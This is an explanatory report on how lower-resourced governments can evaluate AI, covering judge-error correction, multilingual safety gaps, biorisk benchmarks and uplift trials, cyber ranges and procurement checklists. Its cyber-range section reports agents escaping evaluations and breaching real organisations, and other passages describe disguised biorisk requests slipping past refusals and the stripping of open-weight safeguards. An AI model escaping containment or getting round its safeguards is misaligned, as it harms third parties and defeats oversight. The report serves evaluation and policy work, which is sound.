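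After correction for the judge's errors, the chatbot is safer in English than in Kiswahili, although the judge's uncorrected scores show the opposite. For example, of 10,000 Kiswahili replies, 612 are bad. The judge catches half of them, 306, and wrongly marks down 94 of the 9,388 good ones, so it counts 400 bad replies, or 4%. A ministry that allowed up to 5% would have approved the Kiswahili version, even though 6.1% of its replies were bad.

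### Finding the judge's error rates

The ministry needs human grades to measure the judge's two error rates. Doctors who read Kiswahili grade a random sample of replies without seeing the judge's grades. The sensitivity is the share of replies the doctors called bad that the judge also called bad, and the specificity is the share they called good that the judge also called good. Each language needs its own pair of rates.

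Bad replies are rare, so in a random sample of 150 Kiswahili replies, the doctors might find only ten. If the judge caught five of them, its estimated sensitivity would be 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to 81%. In the example above, this puts the true failure rate anywhere from about 4% to 17%, so the ministry still wouldn't know which language was safer.

If the doctors found 100 bad replies and the judge had caught 50 of them, the range would narrow to between about 5% and 8%. But at a failure rate of 6.1%, the doctors would have to read more than 1,600 replies to find 100 bad ones. The ministry's whole test has only 1,500 replies, so the doctors might as well grade them all without the judge. The correction is most useful for much larger tests, or when several regulators can share the same graded sample.

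Testers can reduce the number of replies people must read by deliberately looking for bad ones, for example by including replies from a weaker chatbot. These bad replies must resemble the failures of the product under test, or the estimate will be wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also proposes a way to decide, as labelling proceeds, which kinds of replies need more human labels.

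Small errors in specificity matter too, because good replies far outnumber bad ones. If the judge's specificity in Kiswahili were 0.97 instead of 0.99, the corrected failure rate would drop from 6.1% to 2.1%, and Kiswahili would be the safer language again. If it were 0.95, the formula would give a negative rate, which is impossible, so at least one input must be wrong.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states that the formula also needs a judge that does better than guessing. As a judge gets closer to guessing, the denominator approaches zero and the result becomes unstable. The ministry should replace such a judge rather than correct it.

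*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that to reuse a graded sample for another model, testers have to assume that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on both models. This assumption is risky if one chatbot tends to refuse plainly and the other tends to give a warning followed by harmful advice, which judges often miss. Two ministries that share a language could pool their graded replies, but each should check a few dozen replies from its own chatbot before relying on the result.

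### Gaps in multilingual safety

Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly agrees that safety is weaker outside English, though some of the striking figures need careful interpretation. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* cites a study by Singhania and colleagues (2025) that found up to 195% more safety failures in non-English conversations than in English. The English tests had only one message each, while the others had several, so conversation length may explain some of the difference. The same note cites Abdullahi and colleagues (2026), who used questions from 155 African experts and concluded that English-centred benchmarks overstate how safe models are in other languages.

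*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models on 6,000 prompts in 12 South Asian languages and found that safety judgements agreed across languages only 12.8% of the time. Agreement among 12 languages is a demanding standard. If the figure counts prompts that received the same label in every language, then even languages that each independently matched a common label 84% of the time would all agree on only about 12% of prompts. The study also used GPT-4o as a judge, so some of the differences may come from the judge rather than the tested models.

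Training is a likely cause of the gap. Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests by training it on examples of good and bad replies. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) finds that few researchers have worked on such data in several languages, and that the field relies heavily on English. *MPO* (2025) measured how strongly three models favoured the safer of two replies, and found the preference significantly weaker in languages with less training data. The researchers translated their 100 examples by machine, so poor translations could explain part of the difference.

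Adding translated examples may not be enough. *The Language Barrier* (2024) reported that safety training in widely used languages made a model less harmful, but that training in languages with little data brought little or no improvement. That experiment used older models, and better ones may learn more from the same examples.

Another option is a guard model, a separate filter that checks what goes into and comes out of a chatbot. *IndicGuard* (2026) offers one for Indian languages, but its developers relied partly on reused and translated material because good local data was scarce. Such a filter may miss the same slang and local references that a translated test leaves out, so it could pass if the ministry tested it with translated prompts. A company whose chatbot fails in the national language may therefore have no quick way to fix it, and the ministry may have to license only the English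 version or require a nurse to check replies in the national language.

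## Tests for biological and other critical risks

Tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon should be well suited to sharing between countries, because they are expensive to build and viruses and laboratory methods are the same everywhere. But the owners of the best tests restrict access to them, since publishing the questions could help an attacker or invalidate the test. A country that wants to test for these risks therefore can't simply download the best tests.

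Evaluators cannot ask an amateur to build a weapon with a model's help. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that they therefore rely on substitute tasks, which range from multiple-choice questions to trials with people. More realistic tasks usually give better evidence, but they cost more and are more dangerous to share.

### Exam questions

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) contains about 4,000 four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, and the questions cost more than $200,000 to develop. To avoid publishing anything dangerous, the team asked about knowledge that comes before, is closely related to or forms part of what an attacker would need. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team removed sensitive and export-controlled material.

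A model that scores low on WMDP probably can't help much with an attack, because it lacks the relevant knowledge. High scores, which are now normal, are ambiguous, because a model may know the facts but be unable to combine them into a working plan. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) found WMDP largely saturated by June 2025 and thought many of its questions resembled a science quiz.

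The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is harder than WMDP and closer to laboratory work. SecureBio, an American biosecurity non-profit, developed it with virologists, who wrote questions about experiments that had gone wrong. The answers are meant to be impossible to find online. Each question has four to ten statements, and the model must select exactly the correct ones. Blind guessing succeeds at most about 6% of the time, compared with 25% on WMDP. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, according to Ho and Berg.

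Models now do much better than that. For its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI developer Reflection tested 13 open-weight models on a July 2026 version of the test, using only the 107 questions without images. Experts had scored 21.1% on those questions. Reflection's own model, Beam, scored 52%, and the best model scored 56.4%. With so few questions, the margin of error on Beam's score is nearly 10 percentage points either way, so it's unclear which of the two models is better, but both clearly outscored the experts.

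VCT measures only whether a model can answer questions. Reflection notes that the result doesn't show whether the model would agree to help with something harmful, or whether a person could carry out its advice in a laboratory.

Tests will need harder questions as models improve. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined tests of dual-use biology, meaning knowledge with both legitimate and harmful uses. Many tasks no longer provided useful information about new models. Recent gains were concentrated in a harder group of tasks that still did, and the researchers thought these were more relevant to real risks. A country that relied on an old public benchmark could therefore miss most of the recent gains.

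### Agent tasks and tests of safeguards

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on three kinds of task: designing pieces of DNA that fit together, programming a laboratory robot, and finding weaknesses in the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Each task corresponds to a step in a possible path to harm, though the three don't cover the whole path.

For comparison, the researchers recruited biologists who could also program. The biologists had up to five hours per task and spent 175 hours in total. Their average scores were between 0.20 and 0.33 out of 1, and every model tested beat the median expert on all three tasks. But some of the experts' mistakes were in programming, so the models' lead partly reflects skill at writing code.

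Software scores these tasks, so a design that passes might still fail in practice. For the robot task, Liu and colleagues ran a model's instructions on a real machine three times, and all three runs assembled the DNA correctly. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that agents could also take the first steps in using specialised biological software, and recommended further tests of whether agents can design things with it.

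Refusals make such scores hard to interpret. In ABC-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt at the task about suppliers' checks. This shows that their safeguards worked on that request, but it doesn't show what the models could have done without them. To find out, a tester needs a version that does not refuse, and only the developer of a closed model can supply one.

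Other tests measure safeguards. *BioTIER* (2026) presents a benchmark that checks whether a model refuses high-risk biological requests and still answers ordinary scientific ones, since a model that refused everything would be safe but useless to a hospital laboratory. In Reflection's own general safety test, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. Yet it refused no attempts at the ABC-Bench task on suppliers' checks, which is deliberately worded to hide its purpose. A high refusal rate on openly harmful requests may therefore be a poor guide to how a model handles disguised ones.

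A middle-income country could contribute to safeguard tests by supplying speakers of its languages. Models often refuse harmful requests less reliably outside English, and a foreign laboratory may have nobody who can write a convincing request in Hausa or check the reply. Local speakers could do both under the laboratory's security rules, and the country would not need to build its own laboratory.

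### Studies with people

Early uplift studies found little difference between people with and without access to a model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of 100 participants in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild advantage over the internet alone, and the advantage was not statistically significant. RAND, an American research organisation, found no significant difference in quality between attack plans written with and without a model.

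Stronger models have since greatly improved novices' performance on computer-based biology tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little biology experience problems from eight sets of tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. People with access to models were 4.16 times more accurate than people with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information.

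The models often did better alone than the people using them did, so some of the improvement may have come from people passing on a model's answer, which they could do without understanding it. In a laboratory, they would have to carry out the advice by hand.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help novices with laboratory biology. The study ran in a Massachusetts laboratory between June and August 2025 with 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main methods. After safety training and a four-hour lesson on using language models, 77 participants were randomly given access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to the internet only. The models ran without safety classifiers, the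 separate filters that block dangerous requests.

Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, and used a type of virus common in gene therapy. The organisers gave them goals but no instructions, so they had to work out the methods and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

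The main measure, chosen in advance, was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Result | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

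The models made no significant difference to the main result. Growing cells was the only task where success rates differed significantly, and only among people who attended nearly every session. People with models also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, so the models seem to have helped people start and keep going more than they helped them finish.

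Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that people with language models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a modest reduction in the chance of success to more than a doubling. Because the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, it is weaker evidence than a planned one would be.

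The trial found no significant difference on its main measure, but it was too small to rule out an important effect. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group to finish. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The way participants used the models also limited how much the models helped them. About 40% of those with access to models never uploaded a photograph for advice, and heavier use did not predict success at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because video can show how to handle equipment better than text.

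### Why the trial does not settle the matter for 2026 models

The participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Some of the problems they had may have eased since then. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave them wrong sequences and materials. In ABC-Bench, the newer Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect score on a DNA design task whenever it did not refuse, though it had programming tools. Hong and colleagues say that specialised biology tools have also improved and that people may become better at getting useful help, so their result may not be a good estimate of the worst case.

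The set-up could have biased the result in either direction. Participants received a working laboratory and its materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. But they had only eight weeks and no strong reason to persist, while a real attacker might spend years and recruit someone with training.

None of this shows that 2026 models help novices much more in a laboratory. The 2025 models also did well on benchmarks, but this did not carry over to finished work. Finding out would require a new trial, and the first used more than 22,000 hours of participants' paid time. Nobody can repeat that for every new model, so regulators will usually have to rely on cheaper tests without knowing exactly how the scores relate to real harm.

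### Why nobody simply publishes the whole suite

Some test material is an information hazard, meaning that it could cause harm just by becoming known. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, point out that the hazard is not limited to the test questions. A result can reveal that a new form of attack is possible. Someone could also use the test data to train a more dangerous model, or copy the prompting methods that testers used to bring out a model's full capabilities.

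Publishing questions also makes them less useful for testing, which is why MLCommons keeps half of AILuminate's prompts private. Studies with people have the same problem. In Zhang and colleagues' study, some participants found questions from two public benchmarks online, and the researchers stopped collecting data for one of the benchmarks early.

Replacing leaked questions requires specialists who are hard to find. A country may have only a handful of virologists who could write such questions, and most will be busy with public health. Paying them may be a smaller obstacle, since Liu and colleagues paid their experts $200 per completed task, or about $7,000 for the 34 results they used. Automated grading may eventually reduce the work, but Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* that their grader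 needed more rigorous checks before anyone could be sure it worked.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Ho and Berg complain that developers describe many private tests too briefly for outsiders to tell what the results mean. In one of Anthropic's trials, people with only the internet scored 25%, and the threshold for serious concern was five times that score, or 125%. Anthropic did not explain whether scores could exceed 100%, though it could have published the range of possible scores with little risk of helping a terrorist.

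### Cyber ranges

Tests of hacking ability raise many of the same problems. A cyber range is an isolated network built for practising attacks. Testers give an agent control of one computer and a goal, such as reading a file on another, and record how far it gets. Li and colleagues divide an attack into gathering information, preparing a way in, breaking in, and exploiting the access gained. Multiple-choice questions can test knowledge of each stage, but a range can show whether an agent can carry out the stages as a single attack.

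Cybersecurity tests are easier to score than biology tests because the agent either reads the file or doesn't. Their details also need to stay secret for less time. Once people have repaired a software flaw, the exercise built on it becomes much less dangerous and the testers can consider publishing it, whereas there is no equally quick repair for a dangerous biological virus.

Unlike a test in which an agent only designs DNA on a screen, a cyber test can do harm while it is running, because the agent can escape the test environment and attack real computers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during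 cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic later announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations.

Any organisation that hosts such tests therefore needs secure containment. Shevlane and colleagues recommended isolating risky models, controlling and monitoring their network access, and preparing to stop their actions quickly. A small agency that ran a free hacking benchmark with a capable agent on its office network could cause the kind of incident it was trying to prevent. Even a well-run host can't assume that a developer will keep external testing open.

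### Four ways to serve a country without its own facilities

A country that can't build a secure laboratory or a cyber range could use public test questions, ask a trusted body to run tests, send staff to that body, or receive a summary of its results.

| Option | What the country gets | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public questions | Its own score for a model | An engineer, and API fees or rented chips | Nearly all strong models score high |
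| Tests run by a trusted host | Scores on restricted tests | An agreement with the host, and the developer's permission for some tests of closed models | The host controls the schedule and the methods |
| Vetted staff at the host | First-hand knowledge of the tests | Skilled people who pass the host's checks | Staff may leave, and secrecy limits what they can report |
| A summary of results | The host's findings | Someone able to judge them | The country can't check the work |

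Public test questions are useful mainly for weak models. If a local company trained a small model, a low score on WMDP would be good evidence that the model added little biological risk, and running the test would take a few hours' work. A leading model would probably score high, and the government would learn nothing from that result.

Hosted testing makes sense when the country wants to test a model that the host has not examined, or to test a model's safeguards in a national language. The country would send its request and receive scores, refusals and a description of the method, but not the questions. It could check the host's work with little extra work by including a model with published results. If the host tested Beam on the same virology questions and got a score far from the published 52%, the difference would need an explanation.

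Sending staff costs more but leaves the country with people who understand how such tests fail. Two engineers who spent six months with a host would learn to recognise when an agent failed because a tool was broken or scored low because it refused tasks. They could then use these skills to test ordinary products at home. A country with few such engineers might struggle to spare them and could easily lose them to better-paid jobs abroad.

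A summary is the cheapest option and could reach every country. To be useful, it should give the model version, the tools available, the number of attempts, the refusal rate, a human comparison and the margin of error. It should also state whether the safeguards were on, because a reassuring result with safeguards on means little if people can get around them. The host can provide all these details without revealing a dangerous question.

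Most middle-income countries would probably do best with good summaries and a few trained staff, plus hosted tests for particular concerns. The staff would make the summaries much more valuable because they would know what to ask about them. This arrangement still depends on a host willing to share bad news about its own country's products, and on domestic law that allows a regulator to act on that news.

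### Open-weight models

A country can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission, and computing power needn't be a serious barrier. Beam's 501 billion parameters take up about 500 gigabytes at one byte each, which would fit on eight H100 chips. Renting those chips at $2.50 an hour each would cost $20 an hour. The country would still need SecureBio's permission to use the restricted questions.

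The results so far give reason to run these tests. On SecureBio's test of practical knowledge about human pathogens, all 13 models that Reflection tested beat the human reference score of 31%, and Beam scored highest at 61%. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that another open-weight model, Meta's Code World Model, had been roughly level with human experts on this test and VCT. The two reports may have used different versions of the tests, so the gap between their results is only a rough sign of progress.

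A country can't count on the developer's safeguards in an open-weight model. With a closed model, the developer can filter requests, watch for suspicious users and close their accounts. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without filters and train it further to weaken its refusals. Li and colleagues add that further training can restore dangerous knowledge the developer removed. Beam's 88.9% refusal rate therefore describes the model as Reflection released it, not the version a determined attacker would use.

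Evaluators should test an open-weight model both as released and after a serious attempt to remove its safeguards. They should run the second test at a secure host, because the altered model is itself dangerous and a leak would save an attacker the work of removing the safeguards.

Regulators should also read developers' own risk ratings carefully. Reflection rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning that Beam does not materially add to the threat compared with similar open-weight models. This is a reasonable way to judge one release, since withholding Beam would do little if equally capable models were already available. But the models in a long series, each slightly more capable than the last, could all receive this rating while the total risk grew a great deal. To plan for a biological attack, a country needs to know the total risk, which these ratings don't measure.

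A government's options after a bad result are also different. If the health chatbot ran on Beam, the ministry could refuse it a licence, but that would not reduce the risk of a biological attack, because an attacker could download Beam directly. The government would do better to make it harder to turn a model's advice into a weapon, for example by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check every order, as Li and colleagues suggest.

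## Common checklists for buying and deploying AI

A health ministry has more control over a chatbot it buys than over models that an attacker can download. Even before it has engineers or test software, it can write a checklist that the company must satisfy before the ministry signs the contract, opens the chatbot to patients or pays the final bill. Ministries already employ people who can read a contract and question a company, and those people can check most of the items.

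### What a checklist item contains

Each item on a checklist for buying or deploying AI contains a claim about the product, the evidence the company must supply, the condition that evidence must meet, a named person who decides whether it does, and a consequence if it doesn't. A list of principles can't replace these items. If a ministry asks for a chatbot that is "safe, fair and transparent", every company will promise one, and officials won't know when to refuse.

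For example, many lists of principles call for human oversight. A checklist could turn this into the claim that a patient can reach a nurse from any conversation with the chatbot. Ministry staff would test the claim by sending 50 trial messages at different hours, and the item would pass if a nurse answered every one within ten minutes. The head of the nursing line would sign the item. If nurses missed messages at night, the chatbot would close at night. Without the time limit, the company could count a reply the next morning as a success, and without a named person to sign, each office could assume that another had checked.

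The consequence needs the most thought. Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, argues that transparency reports and voluntary commitments work only where courts, regulators and the press can turn a disclosure into a penalty. A ministry in a country without strong institutions should therefore choose consequences it can impose itself, such as withholding a payment or keeping a feature switched off.

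### Existing tools and what they make a user do

Four published tools often come up when governments look for a checklist, and they ask for very different kinds of work.

| Tool | What the user does | What the user has at the end | Does anyone test the product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Sets up procedures for managing AI across an organisation | A certificate for the organisation, if an outside firm approves | The organisation decides how |
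| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Works through four functions: govern, map, measure and manage | The records the user chooses to keep | It recommends testing but sets no pass mark |
| Responsible AI Assessments | Hands over documents and answers assessors' questions in two meetings | A report of three to five pages on risks and remedies | Sometimes, through an optional set of measurements |
| UNESCO red-teaming playbook | Gathers people who try to provoke harmful replies | A record of the failures they found | Yes |

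ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, call it a low bar because it certifies an organisation's procedures and documents, not how any system behaves. Dias, by contrast, counts checks on organisations among the easy early gains for developing countries. A certificate can help show that a company has a procedure for handling complaints, but not that its chatbot recognises a heart attack. Making the certificate compulsory could shut out small local firms, since nearly all recognised certifiers are in rich countries.

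The NIST framework, from the American standards agency, is voluntary. It helps companies decide who should do what internally, but they have to choose the measurements and thresholds themselves.

*Responsible AI Assessments* (Martín Zamorano, González Vizuet and colleagues, 2024) describes the assessments that GIZ, Germany's development agency, designed with the auditing firm Eticas for projects in Africa and Asia. Assessors read the project's documents and hold a short call to choose the main risks. About two weeks later, they hold a longer session with the developers, outside experts and preferably some users. They have to adapt each general question to the case. For a system that predicts coffee harvests, "How do you ensure your data to be representative" became a question about regions, altitudes and farming practices. For the health chatbot, it might become "Which districts did the people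 who wrote the test questions come from?"

A small assessment takes 18 to 20 hours of work over a few weeks, according to GIZ's *Five FAIR Forward Products for replication & Replication Kit for AI Practitioners* (2026), which reports more than 16 uses so far. One assessment, of a chatbot-like service that advises farmers in Kenya and India, produced findings that a ministry could also get by asking questions. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that the service's developers had checked its answers carefully but had no organised defence against users who manipulate it with hidden instructions, and no plan for AI incidents. It was also unclear who would answer for bad advice, because several organisations supplied the data, models and services.

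*Ethical crash test for AI?*, from Germany's development ministry (BMZ), compares such an assessment to a crash test for cars. The comparison is generous, because the assessors mostly read documents and talk to people. Martín Zamorano and colleagues warn that the method is no substitute for an audit and that using it once gives only a snapshot. Their seven pilot cases included a chatbot in Kenya, but they mostly tested supervised AI, which learns from labelled examples. They say the method still needs to be evaluated for its suitability to generative AI. Galdon Clavell and Magaard say a newer edition has separate guidance for systems built on language models.

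The playbook *Red Teaming Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (Chowdhury, Skeadas and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a test. It assigns roles to subject experts, technical staff, senior leaders and a facilitator, with about one helper for every 20 participants. Subject experts need no extra computer skills. The people who built the model may attend but must not control the exercise. The playbook also recommends that an outside organisation run the platform and analyse the results if the budget allows, so a ministry may have to pay for help.

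None of the four specifies how many missed heart attacks are too many. The ministry could use the GIZ questions to identify its claims and a red-teaming session to find failures nobody had thought of, but it would have to write the pass conditions itself.

### Procurement as the lever

Public procurement in low- and middle-income countries averages 13% of GDP, or roughly $5.4 trillion a year, according to the Center for Global Development's *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate Quality AI Products and Services*. AI is still a small part of that spending, but the think tank expects it to grow. Officials already receive many offers from AI vendors and worry that they can't judge the quality. The best-known purchasing guides, from bodies such as the World Economic Forum and the British government, are often more than five years old. Most of their advice also assumes a rich country with many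 suppliers and plenty of administrators.

The Center for Global Development distinguishes three situations, and a checklist works differently in each. If the chatbot already exists, the ministry can ask for test results before it signs. If a company will build the chatbot to order, there is nothing to test yet, so the ministry has to judge the company and write the checklist into the contract as conditions for later payments. If no company offers anything suitable, the government can attract companies with a prize for the best performance on a shared test.

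Legislation often doesn't give a ministry the power to demand access to a foreign company's product, but the ministry can refuse to buy a product it can't test. A contract can also require the company to meet a set level of performance. The Center for Global Development asks whether such contracts would make it easier to change suppliers, or whether benchmarks go out of date too fast. The danger-sign test should stay useful longer than most, because the symptoms of a heart attack don't change when a new model comes out.

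Testing can be expensive compared with the product. GIZ estimates that a simple chatbot for one government service costs around €30,000 and a complex multilingual one around €120,000, plus advisory services. In the earlier example of ten ministries sharing a test suite, each spent $66,400 on adapting and running it, which is roughly half the price of the complex chatbot and more than the price of the simple one. Few buyers would accept this for a single purchase, so the ministry should plan to reuse the adapted test on later versions and rival products.

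A public chatbot can also reach many people before anyone has checked it thoroughly. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a chatbot called Mbaza gave information in Kinyarwanda to more than 2.3 million people in Rwanda, a low-income country. GIZ, which helped develop it, reports how many people it reached and how it relieved call centres, but neither measures how often its answers were right.

Procurement rules don't apply to a private bank that uses AI to decide who gets a loan. They can also miss donated systems. In May 2026, Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a $200 million partnership for health, education and economic programmes in low- and middle-income countries. A ministry that receives a free system may never hold a tender, so the conditions have to go into the grant agreement. Galdon Clavell and Magaard want funders to require independent evaluation and to pay for it from the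 project's budget. They know of no major funder that does so. Both work for Eticas, which sells audits and would gain from such a rule, but that doesn't affect the proposal's merits.

### A checklist for the patient chatbot

The ministry could attach the checklist below to its contract. The numbers are illustrative, and the ministry's own doctors and lawyers would have to revise them. "Common" items could read the same in every country, while "local" ones depend on a country's laws, languages or staff.

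| Claim | Evidence | Pass condition | Who signs | If it fails | Common or local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot does only what the contract allows | A list of every feature, and a demonstration | Every feature is on the contract's list of permitted uses | Ministry project manager | The company switches off the extra feature | Common form, local list |
| It sends patients with danger signs to urgent care | Full logs of 300 different questions in each language, with doctors' grades | No failures | Chief medical officer | It gives no advice on symptoms in that language | Common signs and rubric, local questions |
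| Patients understand its advice | 50 patients from several districts read replies and explain what they would do | At least 48 describe the right action | Head of patient services | The company rewrites the replies and repeats the trial | Local |
| It never shows one patient another's records | A week of red teaming on the full product, using invented patients | The team obtains no records | Head of information security | The link to appointments stays off | Common |
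| The company handles patients' data lawfully | A list of every place and firm that receives the data | Data-protection law permits each one | Ministry lawyer | No real patient data enters the system | Local |
| A patient can reach a nurse | 50 trial messages at different hours | A nurse answers each within ten minutes | Head of the nursing line | The chatbot closes at the hours that failed | Local |
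| The ministry can test the product at any time | A contract clause and a working test account | Ministry staff complete a trial run | Procurement officer | The ministry doesn't sign | Common |
| The company reports changes in advance | A practice notice with the model version and new documents | It arrives 14 days ahead and allows a retest | Ministry engineer or contractor | The old version stays in use | Common |
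| Somebody can stop the chatbot quickly | A drill with an invented harmful reply | The official on duty switches it off within an hour | Director of digital services | The launch waits for a successful drill | Common procedure, local contacts |
| The public can see the results | A clause allowing publication, and the report | The report, including failures, appears before launch | The ministry's most senior official | The launch waits | Common |

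Only the items on danger signs and patients' records need technical testing. The others need documents, a test account, volunteers or a drill. A ministry that can't yet run these tests could sign a contract on those terms and launch a limited version with fixed answers about opening hours and vaccination days. Once it had found someone to run the tests, it could add advice on symptoms and access to appointments.

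Each pass condition still has a margin of error. Asking 300 questions in each language, instead of 300 in total, keeps the upper bound on the failure rate at about 1% in both languages. The nursing item is much weaker, because nurses could reply promptly to all 50 test messages and still miss up to about 6% of messages in practice. That may be acceptable if the chatbot also gives the emergency number.

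The common items are mostly contract terms and security checks, so one country's lawyers could draft them for others to adapt. A company may also find it harder to refuse a test account when several ministries ask for it in the same words. The local items take more work, and copying them could be dangerous, because a ministry using its neighbour's list could approve a chatbot that gives patients the wrong emergency number.

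### When people fill in the form and nobody tests

The main danger is that people complete the paperwork without examining the product. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite New York City's Local Law 144, which requires a yearly bias audit of software that employers use in hiring. Fewer than 5% of the employers it covers published an audit, and those that did reported acceptable results. The audits compare overall selection rates, so a system can pass and still treat a particular group badly at one stage of hiring.

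A poorly chosen number can have the same effect. Eticas audited a model in a Latin American country that scored children so that local offices could decide whom to help. The model's reported score of 0.94 was the chance that it ranked a random child whom the authorities later separated from their family above a random child whom they did not. That score is easy to mistake for 94% accuracy. About 3 children in 1,000 were separated, and the model caught 73% of them at the threshold that triggered alerts.

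If the model scored all 3.9 million children in its data and flagged the top 5%, as it did in the pilot areas, it would flag 195,000 children. About 8,500 of them, or one in 23, would later be separated from their families. The model would miss about 3,200 of the roughly 11,700 children who would be separated. It would have passed a checklist that required "a score above 0.9", but a requirement to report how many children it missed would have prompted a useful debate.

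The best protection is to demand evidence that a company can't produce without testing. A company can write a summary saying "all safety tests passed" without running any, but the ministry can check a full log by sending some of the questions again. If 10% of the company's reported passes were false, repeating a random 30 would expose at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. This would take an afternoon. An honest company's chatbot may also answer differently the second time, so the ministry should ask the company about a single mismatch before accusing it of false reporting.

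The ministry should also fix the pass condition before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, a company or an official can easily decide afterwards that 290 correct answers were enough. Medical researchers have faced the same temptation. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite research on large, publicly funded American heart trials, in which 57% reported a benefit before researchers had to register their plans in advance, and 8% did afterwards. Other changes in medicine may explain part of the fall.

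The parties also need to agree on publication early. Eticas delivered its audit of the child-welfare model in March 2020, but the institutions that had commissioned it never released it. Eticas still can't say whether anyone acted on its recommendations. The development bank that paid for Eticas's audit of Robot Laura, a Brazilian system that warns hospital staff when a patient is getting worse, chose to publish it in full. A clause requiring publication, signed before the test, would have removed that choice in both cases.

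A ministry that has bought a chatbot has an incentive to approve it, especially if the minister has already announced the launch date. Someone outside the project should therefore check a sample of the signed checklist items. Martín Zamorano and colleagues recommend external assessors partly because people close to a project find it hard to ask uncomfortable questions. A national audit office could do this without a new AI agency. The Swiss Federal Audit Office's *Guide Artificial Intelligence Audit* lets auditors combine AI checks with the methods they already use for other projects.

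Careful companies also need a reason to take part. Developers in the GIZ assessments willingly shared code and data, but those who followed every recommendation received no certificate and no advantage in bidding. A ministry can change this at little expense by giving extra points in a tender to companies that hand over complete logs.

### Which risks should come first

Orembo, who works at Research ICT Africa and helps to draft Kenya's AI policy, thinks the global safety agenda focuses too much on model risk and too little on deployment risk. Her examples are credit-scoring systems that shut out informal workers, identity schemes that citizens can't refuse, welfare systems with no way to appeal, and medical translation in languages nobody tested. She accepts that biological weapons and cyberattacks are legitimate concerns, but argues that a model can pass every test for these risks and still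 do harm in a country where nobody can correct its mistakes. She cites a United Nations scientific panel's account of machine translation that rendered "antibiotics" as "insecticides".

Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments across most of the developing world in ten years, although researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector. They report that the child-welfare model predicted which children would enter a programme that separated them from their families, because that was easiest to predict from the data. It could not easily identify children whose mistreatment had never come to the agency's attention. It also scored 16- and 17-year-olds, although its developers had not trained it on that age group.

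Their other cases concern hospitals and policing. In 2,874 records from one Brazilian hospital, Robot Laura's warnings about patients aged 18 to 39 were correct for 67.9% of the men but only 39.3% of the women. In Buenos Aires, court-ordered examinations found that a facial recognition system for catching fugitives had searched for more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list, and a court declared the system unconstitutional.

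This is good evidence that public systems already in use make serious and unequal errors. The evidence on credit is weaker, since neither Orembo nor Galdon Clavell and Magaard measure a case. Most of the audits also count wrong predictions rather than the people who lost help or were harmed because of them. Galdon Clavell and Magaard say such outcome data hardly exists, which is partly why they want funders to pay for collecting it.

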